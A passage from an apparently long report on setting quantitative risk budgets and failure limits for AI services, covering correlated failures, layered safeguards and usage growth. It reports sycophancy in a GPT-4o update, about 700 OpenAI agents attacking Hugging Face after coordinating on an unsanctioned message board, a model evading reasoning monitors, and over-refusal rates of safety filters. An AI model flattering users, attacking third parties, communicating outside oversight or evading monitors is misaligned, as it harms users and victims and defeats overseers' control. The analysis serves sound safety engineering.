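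To see whether reviewers would notice errors, the team secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests an expert can spot an implausible number, at least in that field, but it doesn't show that the remaining numbers were right.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine attack scenarios. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached agreed to take part. They estimated the effect of AI on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because that scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. For all nine scenarios, the team also had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts. The results indicated that the AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the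 nine.

The human and AI estimates for the ransomware scenario show how uncertain the numbers are. The AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. After the simulation combined the estimates, the humans' estimate of the added risk could be more than ten times the AI's. The human experts' average was also above the middle half of the simulated results, so a minority of very high values produced much of the estimated risk.

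How a developer combines such answers can matter more than the answers themselves. Suppose nine experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in a million, well within the limit of 1.7 in 100,000, but the average is about 1 in 10,000, or about six times the limit. A developer working to a lifetime budget should use the average, since the tenth expert may be right and a catastrophe cannot be reversed.

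Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their general method is also weakest for catastrophic harm, which a lifetime budget is meant to limit. Its ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome, not the spread of possible outcomes, so the researchers expect it to underestimate risks in which rare, extreme events cause much of the harm. They recommend modelling those risks separately. The method also assumes that the number of attackers doesn't depend on their chance of success. If AI doubled the chance of success and twice as many people tried as a result, the risk would quadruple, but the model's estimate would only double.

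An estimate of yearly damage can be a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate that making the most advanced models publicly available adds about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. About 73% of this comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud, which do a little harm to each of many victims and fall far short of catastrophe. The calculation starts from an estimate of total cybercrime damage that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and many of the other inputs are illustrative values the researchers chose. For biological attacks, they set out the steps of the calculation but gave no figures for attempts or casualties, because they judged the evidence too thin to support a limit.

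New evidence on biology tends to come from small studies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial comparing how much an early version of the Beam model and a rival model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial had 20 participants and no laboratory work, and one outlier strongly affected the results. The developers concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but such a trial can't support a claim that strong. Even if all 20 people in a trial failed, the true success rate could be as high as 14%.

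One way to use the little evidence available is a method from insurance. *Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses a compound Poisson process, in which harmful events arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size. Suppose that serious AI-assisted attacks happen once in 20 years on average, and that one in 100 of them kills more than a million people. Attacks that large then happen once in 2,000 years on average, and the chance of one within 30 years is about 1.5%. Experience with smaller attacks could eventually show whether the estimated frequency of attacks is right, but the fraction that kill more than a million people would still have to come from judgement, and the estimated rate of the largest attacks is proportional to it.

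### Who owns the budget

A developer can keep to its share only if someone has decided how large the budget is and how to divide it. The 166 experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable limits well before any risky experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in the experiment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, accepts in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that risk thresholds are the most direct link between risk and its effect on society, but calls them hard to implement at present.

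Companies use phrases that could mean almost any share of the risk budget. xAI's framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, focuses on requests that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of catastrophe. If a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year counted as trivial, xAI alone could use three times the 1% budget over 30 years.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes, as an example, that each company must create less than 1% existential risk a month, as judged by third-party assessors. One company at that limit would use up the 30-year budget in a month. Five companies at the limit for a year would together create a 45% chance of catastrophe. A limit per company does little to limit total risk unless someone also limits the number of companies.

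Equal shares also fail if attackers can choose between developers. Suppose four developers meet the limit of 1.7 in a million per attempt, but a fifth developer's safeguards fail in one attempt in 1,000. If 1,000 attackers a year each make one attempt against the fifth developer, and 1% of successes end in catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe within 30 years is about 26%. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic calling safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind saying that its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

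Limits shared by all developers could reduce the incentive to be the least strict. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers commit not to pass certain limits until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour (Business Standard, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but did not say where to set them. One advantage of such a rule is that nobody has to divide a budget. However, perplexity measures what a model can do, so two companies at the same limit could create very different risks if one had much weaker safeguards.

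Dividing the budget by traffic works reasonably well for everyday harms but would suit catastrophes badly. A small developer that lets anyone download its model may create more danger than a large one that runs its model on its own servers because, as Anterola and colleagues note, users can copy a downloaded model and remove its safeguards. The developer also can't recall the model, so releasing it commits part of the budget for every year in which people might still use it. A model that used the full limit of 1.7 in 100,000 a year for 30 years would carry a lifetime risk of about 1 in 2,000, all of which the developer would have to count on the day of release.

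### Spending the budget on benefits

Many people think a large enough benefit justifies some risk of catastrophe. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan warn against taking the choice to slow AI down lightly, because AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour. They still want the government to prepare for a slowdown. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also cites AI's benefits in rejecting a full pause.

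Suppose AI saved 3 million lives a year for 30 years, or 90 million in total. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so accepting that risk would save more lives on average than giving up AI altogether. But people could also delay AI to make it safer. A year's delay would mean 3 million deaths that AI could have prevented, and would be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much safer a year of extra work would make AI, which nobody has measured.

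Gan's scenario gives a rough estimate of how much value customers might lose by waiting. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the plan with the smallest loss that keeps the risk under a monthly limit starts with 7.5 months of safety work and loses 4.1% of the value of AI services over five years. If the research is only just productive enough, the loss is 13% over five years, including all of the value in the first two. Gan reports these losses separately from the risk and doesn't convert one into the other.

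Economists who weigh AI's benefits against its catastrophic risks find that the acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner weighs faster growth against a higher risk of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly, the planner tolerates very little risk however much AI speeds up growth, because more wealth adds less and less to an already comfortable life. If it falls slowly, the planner accepts much more risk, and more still when growth is faster. Two governments that agree on every fact about AI could therefore choose very different risk budgets because they value extra consumption differently.

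The calculation would also change if it counted future generations, since extinction would prevent their lives too. It would change again if it gave extra weight to people who bear the risk without sharing in the benefits. Some politicians would allow no risk budget for the most dangerous systems. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei does not call for a ban because he believes AI can be built safely, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

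## Allowing for failures that happen together

Most of the permitted rates so far limit an average, which doesn't show how failures are spread over time. When one pharmacist misreads a label on Monday and another misremembers a dose on Thursday, the two mistakes are unrelated. But copies of a chatbot all run on the same weights (the numbers set by training) and usually on the same system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before every conversation). An update can change either of these for everyone within a day, so one fault can cause failures in millions of conversations at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

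### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Staff watched the early signs for two days and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced much of the problem, and on Monday they started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

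ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At 3.3 to 3.6 messages each, they would have sent about 1.7 billion a day. If all of these went to GPT-4o, the faulty version answered around 4 billion messages before the Sunday night change. OpenAI did not report how many replies were harmful. If the update caused one reply in 1,000 to break a safety requirement, there would have been about 4 million failures in a weekend.

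The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at this stage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. A larger trial with users would probably not have helped, because it would also have measured how much they liked the replies, and the fault made the replies more pleasing.

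### Two chatbots with the same average

Suppose two versions of the reference chatbot each handle 4 billion messages a day. The first fails at random once in a million messages, or about 4,000 times a day. The second has no failures on 999 days out of 1,000, but on the other day a fault spoils 0.1% of its replies, causing 4 million failures. Averaged over the 1,000 days, that is also 4,000 failures a day. The table again assumes that one failure in 1,000 causes serious harm.

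| | Scattered failures | Rare shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Standard deviation of the daily count | 63 | About 126,000 |
| Serious incidents on a typical day | 4 | 0 |
| Serious incidents on the worst day in 1,000 | About 12 | 4,000 |
| Years with no serious incident | Practically none | About 7 in 10 |

Both chatbots cause an average of 1,460 serious incidents a year, but the second would look flawless in most years. When its fault does occur, hospitals receive 4,000 patients in a day instead of four. Hospitals worldwide could probably cope with that, but if the fault affected only one language, and 100 hospitals served its speakers, each would receive 40 extra patients that day, perhaps all needing the same antidote.

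Very little correlation is enough to cause this. For N messages that each fail with a small probability p, and any two of which have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of failures is approximately:

variance = N × p × (1 + N × ρ)

In the second chatbot, ρ is only 0.001, because if one message failed, the chance that another did rises from one in a million to one in 1,000. But N is 4 billion, so the variance is 4 million times as large as for independent failures, and the standard deviation is 2,000 times as large.

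In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI agents that share a model. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, and they present the work as preliminary and the views as their own. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. Over the worst 1% of days, the chatbot with scattered failures averages about 4,170 failures a day. The one with the shared fault averages 400,000, because its worst ten days in 1,000 are one disaster and nine days without failures. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when agents share a common shock, the average harm per agent in the worst cases stays above a fixed floor however many agents there are. The total harm from a shared error therefore grows with the number of agents, whereas independent errors average out.

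### A separate limit on bursts

The basic equation still gives the right average number of failures, but it understates the harm if harm grows faster than that number, as it does when hospitals fill up. Suppose that a day with F failures causes h × F serious incidents, plus k × F² more from overload. The average of a squared number is the square of its average plus its variance, so if m is the average number of failures a day and V is the variance:

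average harm a day = h × m + k × (m² + V)

Let k be 1 in 4 billion, so overload doubles the harm on a day with 4 million failures. The chatbot with scattered failures still causes about 4 serious incidents a day, while the one with the shared fault now averages 8. Its operator would have to halve how often the fault occurs to bring the average back to 4.

A regulator or operator might also limit large events directly, for example by choosing a point on a frequency–severity curve. The size of a burst is:

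incidents in a burst = messages a day × share of traffic reached × share of replies spoiled × days until repair × h

For the shared fault, this is 4 billion × 1 × 0.001 × 1 × 0.001, or 4,000. If B is the size of the burst, T the serious incidents accepted a year and T_B the large events accepted a year, the operator has to meet the stricter of two limits:

bursts allowed a year = the smaller of T / B and T_B

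With the earlier limit of 10 serious incidents a year, T / B allows one burst every 400 years if scattered failures use none of the 10. If the operator also decides that an event with 1,000 or more serious injuries may happen at most once in 2,000 years, this second limit is five times stricter. The limit on large events would not apply to a burst that injures 20 people, and T / B would allow one every two years.

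Nobody can check a limit of one event in 2,000 years by waiting. Many bursts begin with an update, however, so the operator can treat updates as the exposures. If it makes U updates a year, and g is the chance that a faulty update causes a large event before somebody stops it, then:

share of updates that may be faulty = T_B / (U × g)

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. At that pace, with g at 1 in 10, no more than one update in 1,000 can be faulty (0.0005 / (5 × 0.1)). OpenAI had to withdraw at least one that year for sycophancy, although most sycophantic replies are much less dangerous than a wrong dose. Testing alone is unlikely to make faulty updates as rare as one in 1,000. If the operator reduced g to 1 in 1,000 by catching faults while they are small, one update in 10 could be faulty.

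### Agents that influence one another

Agents that can communicate may fail together even without a faulty update. According to figures from the research institute METR, reported in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI confirmed the 700 figure. The agents were doing training or internal test tasks and were not supposed to communicate, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. The investigators saw only limited records.

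Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives a failure rate of 58%, but that rate is a poor guide to how the next 1,200 agents will behave, because these agents read one another's messages and so did not act independently. If each had independently had a 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have joined, and even 50 would have been almost impossible. Counting the incident as one burst of 700 failures is more useful. Testing one agent at a time would measure how often a lone agent attacks another company, and multiplying that rate by 1,200 could badly underestimate how many would attack together.

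Nagaraj and Lee use a model of epidemics to show how a failure might spread between agents. If each agent is connected to c others on average, and a failure passes along each connection with probability q, the branching ratio is β = c × q. Below 1, an outbreak stays small. Above 1, it can reach a share S of all agents, where:

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

If each agent has 10 connections and the outbreak has a 20% chance of spreading along each one, β is 2 and the outbreak can reach about 80% of the agents. With four connections each, β is 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. Dividing the agents into ten isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to 8% of all agents, though an attacker who compromised an agent in every group could still reach 80%. The formula assumes random connections and a very large number of agents, so it is only a rough guide. A message board connects every agent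 to every other, so among 1,200 agents, a 1 in 1,000 chance of spreading between any two is enough to push β above 1.

### Making a burst smaller

In a staged release, an operator can give an update to 1% of users first. If the fault spoils 0.1% of replies, there would be about 40 serious incidents a day in that group, instead of 4,000 across all users. This works only if the operator measures the right thing. GPT-4o's early users liked the faulty version, so after the incident OpenAI planned an extra trial phase with volunteers who would give direct feedback. A staged release also misses faults that appear later, such as a wrong answer about a drug that suddenly becomes popular because of a shortage.

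**Quick reversal.** A fault that lasts an hour does a 24th of the damage of one that lasts a day, so the burst of 4,000 serious incidents would shrink to about 170. An operator can prepare by keeping the previous version ready to run and deciding in advance who may restore it. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI used the system prompt to partly fix the problem a day or more before it had fully restored the old model. Reversal does not help with actions that nobody can undo, such as a payment to a thief. Nagaraj and Lee find that only preventing such actions or exposing fewer agents to the shared fault lowers the floor, which follows from their assumption that detection comes after the action.

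If two models with unrelated faults each handle half the traffic, the largest burst of failures that one fault can cause is half as big. Bursts happen twice as often, so the average number of failures stays the same, but the variance halves. In practice, different models often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between the models.

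Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much diversity helps. If errors have an average correlation of ρ, using n models leaves this share of the variance of a single model:

share left = (1 − ρ) / n + ρ

| Correlation of errors | Two models | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 82% |

Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 stock-trading scenarios and found that about half the variance would remain no matter how many models they combined. Errors were more alike among more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found more agreement among accurate models, but found that sharing a developer did matter. Seven models is a small sample, and neither study measured safety failures. A bad update like GPT-4o's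 is specific to one company, so a second company's model probably protects users better against bad updates than against errors that both models learned from the same websites.

Shared information can also cause several models to fail at once. In a simulated stock market, Ross and colleagues gave every AI trader the same false commentary, which claimed that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. When AI did all the trading, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the level with random traders alone. Without the false commentary, the AI traders had made prices more accurate. Two chatbots that search the web could likewise both repeat a wrong dose from the same page.

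Users may not gain much by switching, either. Bommasani (2022) found in *Picking on the Same Person* that systems trained on the same data tend to fail the same individuals, so someone who gets a bad answer from one chatbot may get the same bad answer from another. Users may also have few alternatives. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. The report, whose contributors include insurers, advises insurance companies to exclude losses from failures of these upstream providers for now, because one fault could lead to claims from many customers at once. A business that relies on the same model as its competitors may therefore find it hard to insure against a burst of failures.

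### One repair for everyone

A shared fault is also easier to repair. OpenAI removed the sycophantic update for 500 million weekly users in about a day, whereas correcting a bad habit among a million pharmacists could take years of retraining. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make a similar argument about hiring. If every employer uses the same algorithm, its decisions are easy to trace, so discrimination may be easier to find and remove than when many algorithms interact. They warn against relying on the analogy with farming, where a single crop can fail everywhere at once. They add that one system could combine many different algorithms and perform at least as well as those algorithms used separately, although this may not be practical.

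Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) had earlier shown, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, that a group of decision-makers can make worse decisions overall by sharing one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each would otherwise use. This can happen without any sudden fault, so quick repairs would not prevent it.

Quick repair also depends on someone noticing the fault. A fault that spoils 0.1% of replies for one day causes 4 million failures and is likely to make the news. A fault that spoils one reply in a million for 1,000 days causes just as many failures but is harder to notice. It might be a wrong dose for a rarely used drug, repeated to everyone who asks about it. This would cause only 4 serious incidents a day, scattered around the world, and asking the chatbot again would produce the same dose. A patient who asked a second human pharmacist would have a good chance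 of hearing a different answer and realising that one of the two was wrong.

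## Dividing the requirement between the model and its safeguards

The required failure rate applies to what the whole service delivers. If a model gives every user the same wrong dose, nobody is hurt as long as a filter checks each dose against a reference book and blocks the reply. The operator can therefore divide the requirement among the model, filters on messages and replies, checks on accounts, human reviewers and limits on what the system may do. Zhao likewise argues that the requirement for any language model inside a larger system has to be derived from the system's requirement, after allowing for safeguards, recovery and dependencies between components.

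The target calculated earlier for suicide-related messages is at most 1.4 harmful replies per million (1 in 730,000). A model that mishandled 1% of these messages would fail at 7,300 times that rate, so an operator would want to divide the requirement between the model and its safeguards.

### Fault trees and layers of protection

Engineers in nuclear and chemical plants draw *fault trees* to work out how small failures combine into an accident. The accident goes at the top, and the events that could cause it go below, connected by gates. At an AND gate, every event below has to happen, so the engineer multiplies their probabilities. At an OR gate, any one event is enough, so the combined probability is 1 minus the chance that none happens.

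For the chatbot, the event at the top is a harmful reply reaching someone at risk. It happens if the model writes the reply AND the filter fails to stop it. The filter fails if it misjudges the reply OR is not running. If it misjudges 1 reply in 100 and is offline for 1 in 1,000, it fails 1 − 0.99 × 0.999, or about 1.1%, of the time. Outages hardly matter at this error rate, but they would keep the filter's failure rate from falling below 1 in 1,000, however good its judgement became.

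*Layers-of-protection analysis*, which chemical engineers developed in the 1990s, follows one accident scenario through its safeguards. It multiplies how often the danger arises by each layer's *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the layer does not work when needed. In the earlier pressure tank example, the shutdown system was allowed to fail at most once in 2,000 demands. If the company adds a relief valve that fails once in 100 demands, the shutdown system can fail up to once in 20 demands.

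The same method works for the reference chatbot's 730 million suicide-related messages a year:

| Layer | Chance that it fails | Harmful replies that remain, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 in 100 | 7.3 million |
| Filter on the reply | 1 in 100 | 73,000 |
| Separate check of the whole conversation | 1 in 100 | 730 |

Together the layers let through one message in a million, which keeps the service within its limit of 1,000 harmful replies a year. The operator could divide the target differently. With equal shares, each of the three layers could miss 1 in 90. If the model improved to a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the other two layers could each miss 1 in 27.

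Dividing the target between the model and its safeguards also makes testing easier. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent conversations with a new model, a method that cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The target for the whole service, 1 in 1.46 billion messages, is far below that limit. The model's own 1% failure rate on suicide-related messages comes to 1 in 200,000 of all messages, which is at the limit. But an operator that tests each layer only on relevant cases would expect about 10 misses per 1,000 cases.

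### When the layers fail together

Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that 5% of the model's harmful replies also get past both of the other layers, perhaps because all three learned from similar examples and misread the same slang. Then 0.01 × 0.05, or about 5 in 10,000, replies to suicide-related messages would be harmful and reach the user. That is about 360 times the target rate and would cause 365 serious incidents a year instead of one. This kind of shared fault gets through several safeguards for the same user, unlike those in the previous section, which reached many users at once.

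Engineers handle this with the *beta-factor method*, which they devised for duplicated equipment such as two identical pumps. They call the share of failures with a common cause β. With q₁, q₂ and q₃ for the layers' chances of failure:

c = β × q₁ + (1 − β) × q₁ × q₂ × q₃

With β at 5%, the shared part is 0.0005 and the independent part is 0.00000095. A fourth layer that missed 1 in 100 would barely change the total if the shared failures got past it too. For the three layers to meet the target, β would have to be below about 1 in 27,000.

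An operator can estimate β by collecting 1,000 harmful replies that the model wrote and running the other two layers on them. If the layers were independent, there would be a 10% chance of at least one of the replies passing both. If 50 pass, β is about 5%. Showing that β is low enough would be much harder, because it would take about 80,000 harmful replies with none passing both layers.

### What developers have measured

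Developers have published a few measurements of their safeguards, mostly for requests about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) report those for Claude. OpenAI's system card gives figures for GPT-5, and CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports one for the monitor on the older o3 and o4-mini.

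| Safeguard | Dangerous cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude classifiers, first version | About 5% of attacks that would have beaten the model alone | 0.38% of live queries |
| Claude classifiers, 2026 version | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of live queries |
| Monitor for o3 and o4-mini | 1.3% of risky prompts in simulated tests | – |
| GPT-5 topic filter | 4% of biology conversations | 26% of the conversations it flagged |
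| GPT-5 reasoning monitor | 16% of dangerous replies in a hard test | 35% of the replies it flagged |

All of the miss rates are higher than the 1 in 100 in the worked example. Some of the tests used deliberately difficult cases, so the safeguards may do better in ordinary use. None of the figures applies directly to conversations about suicide.

The two stages of the GPT-5 system count as one layer. The topic filter passes biology conversations to the reasoning monitor, which decides whether to block them. A dangerous reply gets through if either stage misses it, so the failures combine as an OR gate. If the stages miss cases independently, the combined miss rate is 1 − 0.960 × 0.838, or about 20%, higher than for either stage alone. OpenAI's tests included cases that an earlier monitor had missed, so 20% is probably too high for typical requests.

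OpenAI also checked the monitor against 60 of the successful attacks on the model from an outside testing contest. The monitor would have blocked 58, and the other two were grading errors. Even with no misses in 58 attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 5%. The sample contained ten attacks from each of six types. If attacks of the same type tend to succeed or fail together, the sample is closer to six independent trials, and the miss rate could be as high as 39%.

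The figure of one weakness in 198,000 queries is not a miss rate either. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk weakness only if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions, and they divided the number of these attacks by all the queries that testers sent. The older system had 13 weaknesses in 695,000 queries. If the new system were no better, testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

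The model's own failure rate is sometimes available separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of the model's replies would not break OpenAI's harassment policy, based on conversations like those in live use. At the reference chatbot's volume, the remaining 0.0466% would be 1.9 million replies a day. OpenAI expects fewer to reach users because other safeguards would stop some, but it doesn't estimate how many.

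### Four ways to close a gap

If a service would cause 365 serious incidents a year and the limit is one, its operator can reduce any of the four terms in N × s × c × h.

The most direct way is to lower c, for example by making a filter stricter, but this usually means refusing more harmless requests. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, warns that filters also tend to flag neutral or supportive comments about marginalised groups, because words for those groups often appear in abusive training examples. A stricter suicide filter might similarly block a mother's message about her son's death.

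Even a low rate of wrong refusals affects many people. At 0.05%, the reference chatbot would wrongly refuse 2 million messages a day, as many as it receives about suicide. At 0.38%, it would refuse 15 million. The refusals are also spread unevenly among users. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how well AI models screen genetic sequences. Of 100 harmless sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. A biologist whose work resembled that test could be refused hundreds of times as often as the 0.05% average across all traffic.

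Reducing s means the chatbot answers fewer at-risk messages. It could offer to connect people who show explicit signs of suicidal intent to a human counsellor. If half of the 1.8 million people who show such signs each week accepted, and each conversation took 30 minutes, the service would need about 11,000 full-time counsellors. Some people would also stop talking rather than speak to a stranger, and the counsellors would make mistakes, which belong in the total.

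The simplest way to reduce h for an agent is to have it ask the user before it does something irreversible. OpenAI lets developers adjust which actions GPT-5.4 has to confirm when it operates a computer. If the invoice agent described earlier asked for approval of all 20,000 payments a year, at a minute each, the operator's staff would spend 333 hours a year on approvals. They would probably start approving payments without reading them, so h would fall by less than the operator hoped.

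Reducing use, N, is the bluntest option, and it helps only if it removes at-risk messages. OpenAI may require developers to provide identity or payment information before using GPT-5 through its API, which discourages some legitimate users along with attackers. It can also suspend accounts, but it calls this "a relatively coarse-grained tool" because it expects valuable security work to trigger its monitors. It therefore runs a separate programme that gives vetted users wider access.

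The reductions multiply, so an operator can combine several measures to reach the factor of 365. Suppose it lowers β from 5% to 0.1%, which brings c down to about 11 in a million. If it also halves s and makes each failure a fifth as likely to cause serious harm, the yearly total is 365 million × 0.000011 × 0.0002, or about 0.8 incidents.

### When to refuse credit for a layer

Sometimes an operator should assume that a layer fails every time. In the worked example, assuming this for one of the three layers raises the conditional rate to 1 in 10,000, or 73 times the target, even if the other two are independent.

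A layer should get no credit for a type of failure it hasn't been tested on. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes two filters that worked normally on text but blocked none of 100 harmful requests in a format they could not read. They also blocked none of 200 harmless requests, so an operator who looked only at false alarms would have thought them excellent. Likewise, a filter with a good record on weapons should get no credit for suicide until it has been tested on that too.

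Test results can also go out of date when the model changes. OpenAI monitors the reasoning that its models write out before acting. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in that reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI also found that Astra was better behaved overall. The model may therefore account for more of the required safety than before and the monitoring for less, in which case an operator that kept the old figure for monitoring would overestimate how much protection it provides.

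Credit for a safeguard is also doubtful when it uses the same model it checks. If a chatbot's output wrongly describes a dose as safe, a copy of the same model is likely to approve it. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that the company uses the same advanced reasoning capabilities to detect misuse, together with human reviewers. The human reviewers matter because, as Zhao points out, agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share.

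A safeguard that shares some machinery with the model may still deserve some credit, though. Cunningham and colleagues compared a separate classifier with a probe, a simple detector that reads the guarded model's internal calculations. The probe and the classifier overlapped less in their judgements than two separate classifiers did, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. Because the study compared safeguards only with one another, an operator would still have to measure how often a safeguard fails on the same cases as the model.

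Human review deserves credit only for the cases that reviewers reach in time. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 3.6 million messages a day as possibly about suicide. At a minute each, checking them would take 7,500 people working eight-hour shifts. If the operator employs 1,000, they can check about 13%, so human review misses at least 87% of harmful replies even if the reviewers never make a mistake. Reviewers who read a conversation the next day can't stop the reply, though they may prevent later ones.

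A safe default can make up for slow review. When a monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary during the training or testing of OpenAI's most capable models, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A review backlog then delays research instead of reducing safety. A chatbot can't leave a suicidal person waiting for half an hour, so its default would have to be an immediate, prepared reply that offers a helpline and keeps the conversation open.

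## Tightening the requirement as use and capability grow

The target of one mishandled message in 730,000 fits a chatbot that receives 2 million suicide-related messages a day. At 4 million a day, a chatbot that still met it would cause two serious incidents a year instead of one, even with the same model and filters. The operator therefore has to recalculate the target as people use the service more and for riskier things.

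Every term in the formula can change over time, so the conditional failure rate allowed at date t is:

c(t) = T(t) / (N(t) × s(t) × h(t))

If the operator keeps T fixed, the permitted rate c is inversely proportional to N × s × h, so small increases in the terms compound. Suppose that in one year messages rise by 20%, the at-risk share by 10% and the harm probability by 50%. The product grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.1 × 1.5, or 1.98, so c almost halves. The average rate, p(t) = T(t) / (N(t) × h(t)), falls by a factor of 1.2 × 1.5, or 1.8.

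### How fast use has grown

ChatGPT grew from 1 billion messages a day in December 2024 to 2.5 billion in July 2025. With T at 1 and h at 1 in 1,000, that growth cut the permitted average failure rate by 60%, from one failure in 365 million messages to one in 912 million. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025) reports that messages grew more than fivefold between July 2024 and July 2025. At that pace, volume doubles about every five months, and ChatGPT would need another nine of reliability every 17 months even if nothing else changed.

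Only user counts are available for later dates. Weekly users rose from 800 million in October 2025 to 1.2 billion in autumn 2026. If each person sends as many messages as before, this growth alone cuts the permitted failure rate by a third. The milestones listed by IT之家 show that the growth was uneven.

| Period | Weekly users | Time to double at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to February 2025 | 200 to 400 million | 6 months |
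| February to October 2025 | 400 to 800 million | 8 months |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 800 to 900 million | About 2 years |
| February to August 2026 | 900 million to 1 billion | Over 3 years |
| September and October 2026 | 1 to 1.2 billion | 7 to 8 months |

A smooth curve drawn through the first two rows would have missed the third. OpenAI reached a billion weekly users seven months later than it had projected, after a backlash to GPT-5 and stronger competition slowed growth in autumn 2025, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). A target based on that projection would have been slightly too strict for months, which does little harm. A target based on the slow growth of summer 2026 would have become too loose within weeks, because 200 million people then joined in 60 days.

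The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* argues that growth is far harder to sustain at a billion users than at a hundred million. The number of users can double only twice more, to 4.8 billion, because a third doubling would exceed the world's population. Population doesn't limit the number of agent actions in the same way, because an agent can work all day without its owner typing anything.

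### Riskier uses

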